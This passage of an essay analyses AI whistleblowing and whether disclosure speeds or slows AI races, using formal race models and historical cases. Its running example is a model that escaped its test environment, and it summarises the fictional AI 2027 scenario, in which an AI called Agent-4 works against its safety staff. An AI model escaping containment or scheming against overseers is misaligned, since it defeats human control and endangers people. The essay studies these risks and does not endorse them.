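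Rewards would do little for most AI insiders under present law, though. A reward set as a percentage of a fine requires a fine, and the company in the running example has not clearly broken any law. Even if it had broken California's SB 53 and the state shared its fines, a 10% to 30% share of the maximum $1 million fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, well under a year's pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. An engineer who would lose $1.1 million in pay and equity, and who puts the chance of winning a reward at one in ten, would need a reward of $11 million to make up for the risk. That would take a fine of about $37 million at a 30% share or $110 million at a 10% share. A flat payment for useful information would suit cases where no law is broken, but somebody would have to decide what counts as useful and find the money.

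### Disputes at AI companies

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

The known facts don't establish that the case is part of a pattern of silencing, which is how Sayidali and colleagues present it. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a complaint about her conduct that coincidentally arrived in the same few weeks. It would help to know when the colleague complained, whether the investigators knew about her objections, and how OpenAI has treated others accused of the same thing. If a law protected her reports, AIWI's proposed 90-day presumption would require OpenAI to produce that evidence.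 Without such a rule, a dismissed employee has to obtain it from the company.

In a similar dispute, Robert Gruendel, who had led product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He said it had fired him days after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure told CNBC that it had fired him for poor performance. Figure doesn't develop frontier models, but the disagreement is typical, because nearly any employer can find fault with someone's work. Many other disputes end in private settlements or arbitration, so the public rarely learns who was right.

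Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had more success in getting someone to act. In December 2023 he found that the company's image generator would produce violent and sexual pictures. CNBC reported that he told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model. He then published an open letter to OpenAI's board, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. He wrote to senators in January 2024 and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March. Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts within days of CNBC's story.

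The press seems to have achieved in days what other recipients had not achieved in three months. But Jones's experience is a weak guide for the researcher in the running example, because anybody with an account could reproduce his findings, and Microsoft could block a few words without delaying a product. A reporter can't repeat a test on an unreleased model, and pausing a training run is far more expensive than blocking a few words.

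### Contracts that work without a court

Employees keep quiet when they don't know that a confidentiality agreement is unenforceable, according to the March 2026 Government Accountability Office report that Sayidali and colleagues cite. This helps explain why so few disputes become public.

Even a little doubt about whether a company can take their equity can keep employees silent. An employee with $2 million in equity who sees a 20% chance of losing it by speaking faces an expected loss of $400,000, even if a lawyer would put the chance at zero. Some employees know they would win in court but can't afford years of litigation. A company therefore has little reason to remove a clause it could never enforce.

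This limits what Senator Grassley's bill can do. It would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure, but an employee who wrongly believes the agreement is enforceable will never make one. Until Congress adopts a version of the SEC's Rule 21F-17 for AI, the easiest remedy is to tell employees what their contracts can and can't forbid.

### Help before choosing a recipient

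Most whistleblowers seek advice too late. In the study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, only 5% of people phoned the advice line before raising their concern with anyone, while 77% phoned after raising it once or twice. By then they had usually revealed who they were and perhaps told someone involved in the wrongdoing.

An independent lawyer is the safest person to start with. A lawyer can read the employment contract, work out which recipients the client can tell with legal protection, and in some programmes submit a report without naming the client. Several of the drug-company whistleblowers told Kesselheim and colleagues that the first step was to hire an experienced lawyer. Cost is more of a problem for AI insiders. Whistleblower lawyers in fraud cases often work for a share of the reward, but a warning about a danger that breaks no law brings no reward, so the client may have to pay by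 the hour.

Third Opinion, a free service from AIWI, is meant to help insiders find out whether a test result is alarming, which lawyers usually can't tell them. An insider sends a question anonymously, leaving out confidential information, and AIWI looks for independent experts who can answer it. The researcher in the running example might ask what checks an expert would want before training resumed on a model that had escaped its test environment. If the experts named checks that the company had already done, the researcher could drop the matter without having accused anyone.

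Asking outside experts a general question is much safer than sending them a company document, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did at OpenAI, but the question can still give the asker away. If only one company has had such an escape, even a general question reveals something, and an expert may guess the rest. Experts who don't see the logs may also give an answer that doesn't fit the case. The researcher should have a lawyer check the wording and send the question from a personal device.

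Psst, another nonprofit, offers an encrypted "digital safe" in which insiders can leave information while its lawyers look for similar accounts from others. This makes it less likely that a warning reflects only the most pessimistic researcher's estimate. Two researchers who separately describe the same escape are more credible than one, and neither has to sound out colleagues at work. But a matching account may arrive after the training has finished, or never, so the safe is better suited to problems that develop slowly than to urgent ones.

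Money for legal defence and living costs matters because disputes last so long. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, helps some of them with legal, psychological and practical needs. A grant that pays for a few hours with a lawyer can prevent a serious mistake, but few charities could support many people through a five-year case. Kesselheim and colleagues suggest temporary financial or medical benefits for whistleblowers who lose their jobs during a case. These would especially help a researcher whose wealth is in shares they can't sell.

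Beri and Baker propose that a government AI office advise insiders before they report, partly because people under severe stress make poor decisions. Such an office would know what evidence its investigators need. But an insider who is unsure whether to trust the government would still want independent advice.

### The data that would settle it

To find out which recipients act on AI warnings, researchers would have to start with all the warnings, including the ones that failed. For each one they would need to know:

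- what the insider reported, when, and with what evidence
- each recipient in order, and how long each took to reply
- whether the recipient obtained evidence of its own, and what changed as a result
- whether independent experts later thought the warning was sound
- whether the insider still had the same job, pay and access to models one and two years later

The experts' judgement matters because a good recipient doesn't act on every warning. A regulator that stopped training after every complaint would score very well if we only counted actions taken. The experts should also judge the warning without knowing whether harm followed.

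Companies and agencies hold most of this information. Companies could start by publishing the figures on reports and departures that AIWI has requested. The SEC publishes figures on tips and awards but could add how many tips led to an investigation, and the EU's AI Office could publish the same figures for its reporting channel. Some figures could be small enough to identify people. For example, a company that publishes "one report, one departure" nearly identifies the whistleblower. An independent body could avoid this by combining figures from several companies and publishing them a year or two late.

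Collecting enough cases would take a while. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 40 comparable reports to each recipient to distinguish one that acts on half of its warnings from one that acts on a fifth. Researchers would also have to compare warnings of similar quality, because insiders may take their strongest evidence to regulators and their vaguest worries to managers.

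Drills could give a partial answer much sooner. With the agreement of a company's board or an agency's head, testers could send a realistic but invented warning through the normal channel and time the response. They could see whether anyone opened it, whether it reached someone who understood AI, and whether that person could order a pause. A drill can't measure how a company would treat a real employee, or whether it would stop an expensive training run. But it would have shown that the Australian inbox where OpenAI sent its warning could go unread for a day and a half.

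## Whether disclosure slows or speeds a race

Even a recipient who acts on a warning can't stop a competitor from reading it and speeding up. The researcher's disclosure would make things worse if the company in the running example paused its training and a less careful rival overtook it, but it would make everyone safer if the rival found the same fault in its own models and paused too. Which outcome is more likely depends a lot on what the disclosure reveals.

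### What a disclosure can reveal

The researcher could tell outsiders that a model can break out of a closed environment, how the company built it, that the company can't reliably control it, or that the company has broken a promise to stop training when this happens.

News of a capability matters most to companies that doubted it was possible or thought it was years away. They can stop exploring alternatives and spend their money on the approach that seems to work. A rival state may start a national programme or try harder to steal the model. The company that built the model loses the advantage of surprise, and its managers may hurry because they expect everyone else to hurry.

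Details of how a developer built its model let competitors skip some of the work. Klaus Fuchs's secrets helped the Soviet bomb programme in the same way. Stealing the model would be worse, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that less ambitious operations can also make a developer lose much of its lead. A developer that loses its lead has less time for safety work, and it will probably respond by letting fewer of its staff see sensitive results.

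Disclosed evidence of danger gives rival engineers a reason to check their own models for the same fault. A rival state might regulate its developers more strictly, or it might see a chance to catch up while the leader deals with the problem. The insider's company faces pressure to pause, which it will resist if it expects no other developer to pause.

Evidence of cheating matters only if someone has made a commitment. An insider can usually expose only their own employer, and rival companies and states can respond by demanding that it stop or by abandoning their own commitments. Some frontier developers have already made their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do, so exposing one developer's cheating could release several companies from their commitments.

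### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of competition to develop the first very powerful AI. It works like this:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
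4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, between 0 and 1, is "enmity". When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

A team that is 0.3 behind in capability can catch up by giving up 0.3 of its safety. When µ is large, differences in capability usually exceed what a team can gain by reducing safety. In the Nash equilibrium, each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

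Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In one, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But the cut also lowers its expected payoff by about ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now faces a higher chance of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en).

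In another condition, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so more capable teams choose more safety.

When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that level without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

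Safety is at most 1 in every condition. The averages below hold when µ is between e and en, and the last column gives the result for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Average chance of disaster | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0% |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | 33% |
| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] | 42% |

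Close races and uneven ones differ greatly, which the averages don't show. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is either 1.4 or 0.7.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% |
| Every capability | 90% | 20% |

A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75, whether its lead is small or large. If both capabilities become public and the lead is small, the follower sees that it could win by being slightly more reckless. The leader also sees this and cuts its safety to 0.1, because the follower could then tie only by giving up all of its own safety. If the lead is large, the leader learns that it can be a little more cautious than before.

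Publicizing every team's capabilities raises the average risk in this example because the winner is then reckless whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are, and close races are fairly common. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak.

The result doesn't always hold. If capability matters less and the teams are less hostile (µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5), the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capabilities and 67% when they know everyone's. With five teams instead of the two in the original example, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%, so publicity makes almost no difference. The five-team case is closer to the situation of frontier developers, several of which compete for the lead.

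Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, because nobody could tell how hard the problem was. Developers now test their models on shared benchmarks and can study each other's released products. They know much less about each other's unreleased models, so a leak about one moves the race towards a condition where everyone knows everything.

### Races that luck can decide

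The team with the higher score always wins in that model, so even a small lead is extremely valuable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model of two states, a state whose score is higher by g wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mg)), where m is the race's "decisiveness". A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20.

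In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is high. In the plotted example, this happens above m = 6. Below that level, a state that learns it has a close rival gains too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can speed up a race. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An insider who had revealed the real Soviet numbers in 1957 might have slowed the race.

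The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect that same year. It showed Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the US government gave its own delayed satellite project a higher priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to do the same. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because other things differed too. South Africa, for example, was never close to overtaking a superpower.

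Emery-Xu and colleagues associate high decisiveness with the late stages of a race, when developers are confident about which investments will work. In 2023, they wrote that experts expected human-level AI to be decades away. Progress has since been much faster than that, so the warning about close, decisive races probably applies more now than it did then. But nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, and an unexpected discovery could still put a trailing company in the lead.

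Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This fits AI better, because a model can escape during testing at any company, including one that never takes the lead. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the loser. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it has less reason to be cautious.

### Openness about methods and about risks

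*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that the effects of openness depend on what is shared. Sharing source code and scientific results narrows the gap between developers, which makes it harder for the leader to pause. If a safety method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is ready, a developer with a lead of two months can't use it without falling behind. The same problem arises if the safe version of a model runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

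Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare but may intensify the race. He considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he wants developers to share information about risks. One of his reasons is that people can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability. An unsafe model may behave well until the stakes are high, so the problem is harder to notice than a failure to write working code. Outsiders are therefore especially useful for checking safety.

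This supports a researcher who discloses the danger but leaves out the training methods. It also gives companies an argument for secrecy, since a company with a lead can be careful. But that argument depends on the company using its lead that way. In the running example, the managers continued training after the model escaped, so protecting their lead would have added very little safety.

Bostrom also notes that some people might aim disclosures at audiences they expect to respond constructively. For example, an insider could send details of a fault through a government office to safety teams at several companies. Each team could then test its own models without learning which company had the problem or how far ahead that company was.

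### When the danger is the news

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone already knows how dangerous it is to cut corners on safety. In their model, people can learn only who is ahead. Their warning about information therefore doesn't automatically apply to a researcher who reveals that an AI system is harder to control than people thought.

A small change to the model, which isn't in the original paper, gives some idea of what would happen. Suppose a team that takes no precautions causes a disaster with probability d, and a team with safety level s causes one with probability d(1 − s). In the original model, d is 1 and everyone knows it. Suppose instead that d is still 1, but both teams think it is 0.5 until an insider reveals the truth. The leader is ahead by 0.4, and both teams know that.

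| Enmity | Leader's safety before | Leader's safety after | True chance of disaster before | True chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |

Before the disclosure, the follower thinks it would have an even chance of success with no precautions, which it prefers to losing. The leader can therefore keep only 0.4 of its safety if it wants to stay in front. When enmity is 0.5, the disclosure convinces the follower that winning without precautions would be worthless, so it stops threatening to overtake and the leader can be twice as careful. When enmity is 1, the follower thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it will still take any chance of winning, however small.

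The follower's beliefs matter more than the leader's. If only the leader learns the truth, its safety stays at 0.4 even when enmity is 0.5, because the follower would still overtake a more careful leader. If only the follower learns it, and the leader knows this, the leader's safety rises to 0.8. A confidential warning to the leading company may therefore do little if its competitors remain complacent. This is a reason to warn the competitors too, through a regulator or the press, in a form they will believe.

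Real disclosures rarely give evidence of only one thing. The escape in the running example is evidence of both danger and skill at breaking into computers, and a rival might respond to either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model in which a large gap between competitors raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A bitter rival that is far behind may have little to lose by taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that if competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

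Fear of disaster can also affect whether rivals race at all. *Against racing to AGI* argues that once people account for the risk of losing control of AI, and doubt that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, racing is no longer the best response to everything a rival might do. Each side may then be willing to stop if it expects the other to stop. Credible evidence of danger would help create that situation, but each side would still need to trust the other before stopping.

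Which danger the insider has found also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up as capability grows. A 1% monthly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 11% over a year. If the company in the running example paused training but kept using the model internally, it would avoid only the danger from a stronger model. The researcher's request should therefore cover both training and internal use.

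### Exposing a broken promise

Exposing a developer that cheats on an agreement can damage the agreement, but the chance of exposure also makes the agreement worth signing. Suppose a developer has promised to pause, and would gain $10 billion by secretly continuing if it isn't caught but lose $30 billion if it is. Cheating pays if the chance of being caught is below 25%. At a 10% chance, the developer expects to gain $6 billion, and at 40% it expects to lose $6 billion. If insiders are likely enough to report cheating, the developer will keep its promise and no disclosure will be needed.

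False accusations can speed up a race. A company that wrongly believes its rival has resumed training may resume its own, and the rival will then resume too. Accusations of cheating should therefore go to someone who can check them, such as an inspector, before other companies have to decide how to respond.

Rivals can also make agreements that rely less on punishment. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the side that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the pact because it benefits. If an insider at the trailing developer revealed secret work on the forbidden technology, the leader would have a reason to stop sharing. When the prize for winning is large, however, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

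### Flyorov and the missing papers

Secrecy can reveal a capability too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He sent calculations and a sketch of a bomb to Igor Kurchatov, who had supervised him before the war. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

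The evidence that the missing papers started the Soviet bomb programme is weak, though people sometimes tell the story that way. A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says it isn't clear that Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says Stalin may never have seen it. Soviet spies had also supplied much better information than a gap in the journals could.

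In July 1941 a British committee of physicists reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that the report persuaded Churchill to go ahead with a bomb, and that Roosevelt approved further work after a briefing that October. A spy got the same report to Moscow that month, but nobody there acted on it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap.

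Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after hearing about German work on a bomb. Holloway estimates that at most about 1,000 people worked on it in early 1945. On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to run a crash programme, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* in Physics Today. More than 600,000 people were involved by 1951. After Hiroshima, Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, and the Smyth Report, an official American account of the US project, helped them choose among possible methods.

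A confidential report about a capability sped up work in Britain and the United States, which trusted it, but had almost no effect in Moscow until a demonstration removed all doubt. AI developers demonstrate capabilities whenever they release a model, so leaks add little unless they concern unreleased models. An unexplained silence would reveal less today than it did to Flyorov, because developers already keep much of their research secret.

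Learning that a rival is behind doesn't necessarily stop a race. Albert Einstein, who signed a 1939 letter warning Roosevelt about a German bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. But when Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany would not build a bomb, the project continued.

### An imagined leak

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025. In the story, the leading AI company, OpenBrain, has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4, and China is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but the evidence is ambiguous because their tests also produce false alarms. An insider leaks a memo about the problem to the New York Times. The public is furious, the government demands more oversight, and a committee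 must decide whether to slow down.

These events are fictional, and even in the story the leak doesn't settle the outcome. The same memo leaks in both endings, but OpenBrain keeps racing in one and shuts Agent-4 down in the other. *AI 2027* explains that its authors wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking "what would happen next", and added the second ending after finishing the first. The scenario is therefore evidence of what they found plausible, and Kokotajlo's own experience may have made him more inclined to imagine that a leak would matter.

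The scenario still shows the difficult part of the committee's decision, which is weighing uncertain evidence of danger against a known lead of two months. That lead is too short for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a closer race, in which two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. In that race, a leak that persuaded only OpenBrain would be even less likely to produce a long pause.

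### Evidence from 2026

The clearest real case of a warning that stopped a release came from another company rather than an insider. Amazon's private report in June preceded the US government's order against Anthropic. A confidential report of danger can therefore slow a release. It may also slow a rival's, though officials haven't said whether Amazon's report influenced their request that OpenAI limit a launch later that month.

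The executives who called for slower development after Jacob Coxon's resignation at least learned that their competitors were worried too. But nobody has published training schedules that would show whether any company slowed down after Coxon's posts.

The November reporting by Mills has a similar limitation, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attributed its delays or new safety requirements to a warning from its staff. Sam Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits, but a senior executive's public proposal is different from an insider's disclosure.

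Mills also reports a debate about whether to keep the most advanced models inside the companies permanently. Keeping them there would stop releases but might not slow the race, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Competitors would know less about each other's capabilities, and outsiders would have fewer chances to find faults. If insiders' warnings led companies to stop releasing models but keep training them, the public could end up less informed and no safer.

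Vague reports about secret models could also speed up a race. Mills's sources didn't say how much more powerful the unreleased models were, and as with Khrushchev's boasts, rivals may assume the worst. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken could set off an arms race between states. Some employees already accuse their leaders of putting competition, including with China, ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

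None of these accounts reports that an insider's warning led a Chinese developer to slow down or a government to change its negotiating position. To test for such effects, researchers would need to compare companies' training plans from before and after a disclosure, but companies keep those plans secret.

### Wording the researcher's report

The researcher in the running example should describe the failure of control in detail and say as little as possible about how capable the model is, because a statement like "Our unreleased model can break into almost any network" gives rivals a reason to build one. If they read instead that the model left its test environment and managers continued training, they have a reason to check their own systems. If the company had promised to pause after an escape, the researcher should quote that promise in the report so that an official can compare it with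 what happened.

The researcher should also ask officials to put the same questions to every frontier developer. An order that stops only one company gives its competitors time to catch up, and the company's managers will object to it for that reason. If every developer has to show that its models can't escape in the same way, careful companies lose less by cooperating. Officials in Washington can't require this of Chinese developers, but they could send those developers a description of the fault that contains nothing useful for building a model.

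The table shows how disclosing each kind of information would likely affect the race. "Cases" means at least one real event supports the entry, "models" means formal models support it, and "argument" means it rests on reasoning alone. Even the entries marked "cases" rest on very few events.

| Recipient | A capability exists | How the company built it | The model is dangerous | The company broke a promise |
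|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insider's own company | Little effect, since managers know (argument) | Little effect (argument) | Slows if directors act; less likely in a close race (models) | Slows if directors enforce the promise (argument) |
| Own government, in confidence | May speed a national programme (cases: Britain and the US, 1941) | Little effect unless it leaks or the state builds its own (argument) | Slows the company concerned; effect on rivals unclear (cases: June 2026) | Slows if officials can enforce the promise (argument) |
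| Press and public, including rival companies | Speeds a close, decisive race; may calm an uneven one (models; cases on both sides) | Speeds (cases: the Smyth Report) | Probably slows, unless rivals fear losing as much as disaster (models) | Unclear: rivals may demand compliance or break their own promises (argument) |
| Rival state | Usually speeds if the state believes it (cases: Sputnik, Hiroshima) | Speeds (cases: Fuchs) | Unclear: the state may take care or try to overtake (models) | Probably speeds unless someone can verify and enforce the promise (argument) |
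| International body | Unclear; depends on which members learn of it (argument) | Speeds if members copy it (argument) | Slows if all developers get the warning together (argument) | Slows by making cheating riskier, if inspectors can check (argument) |
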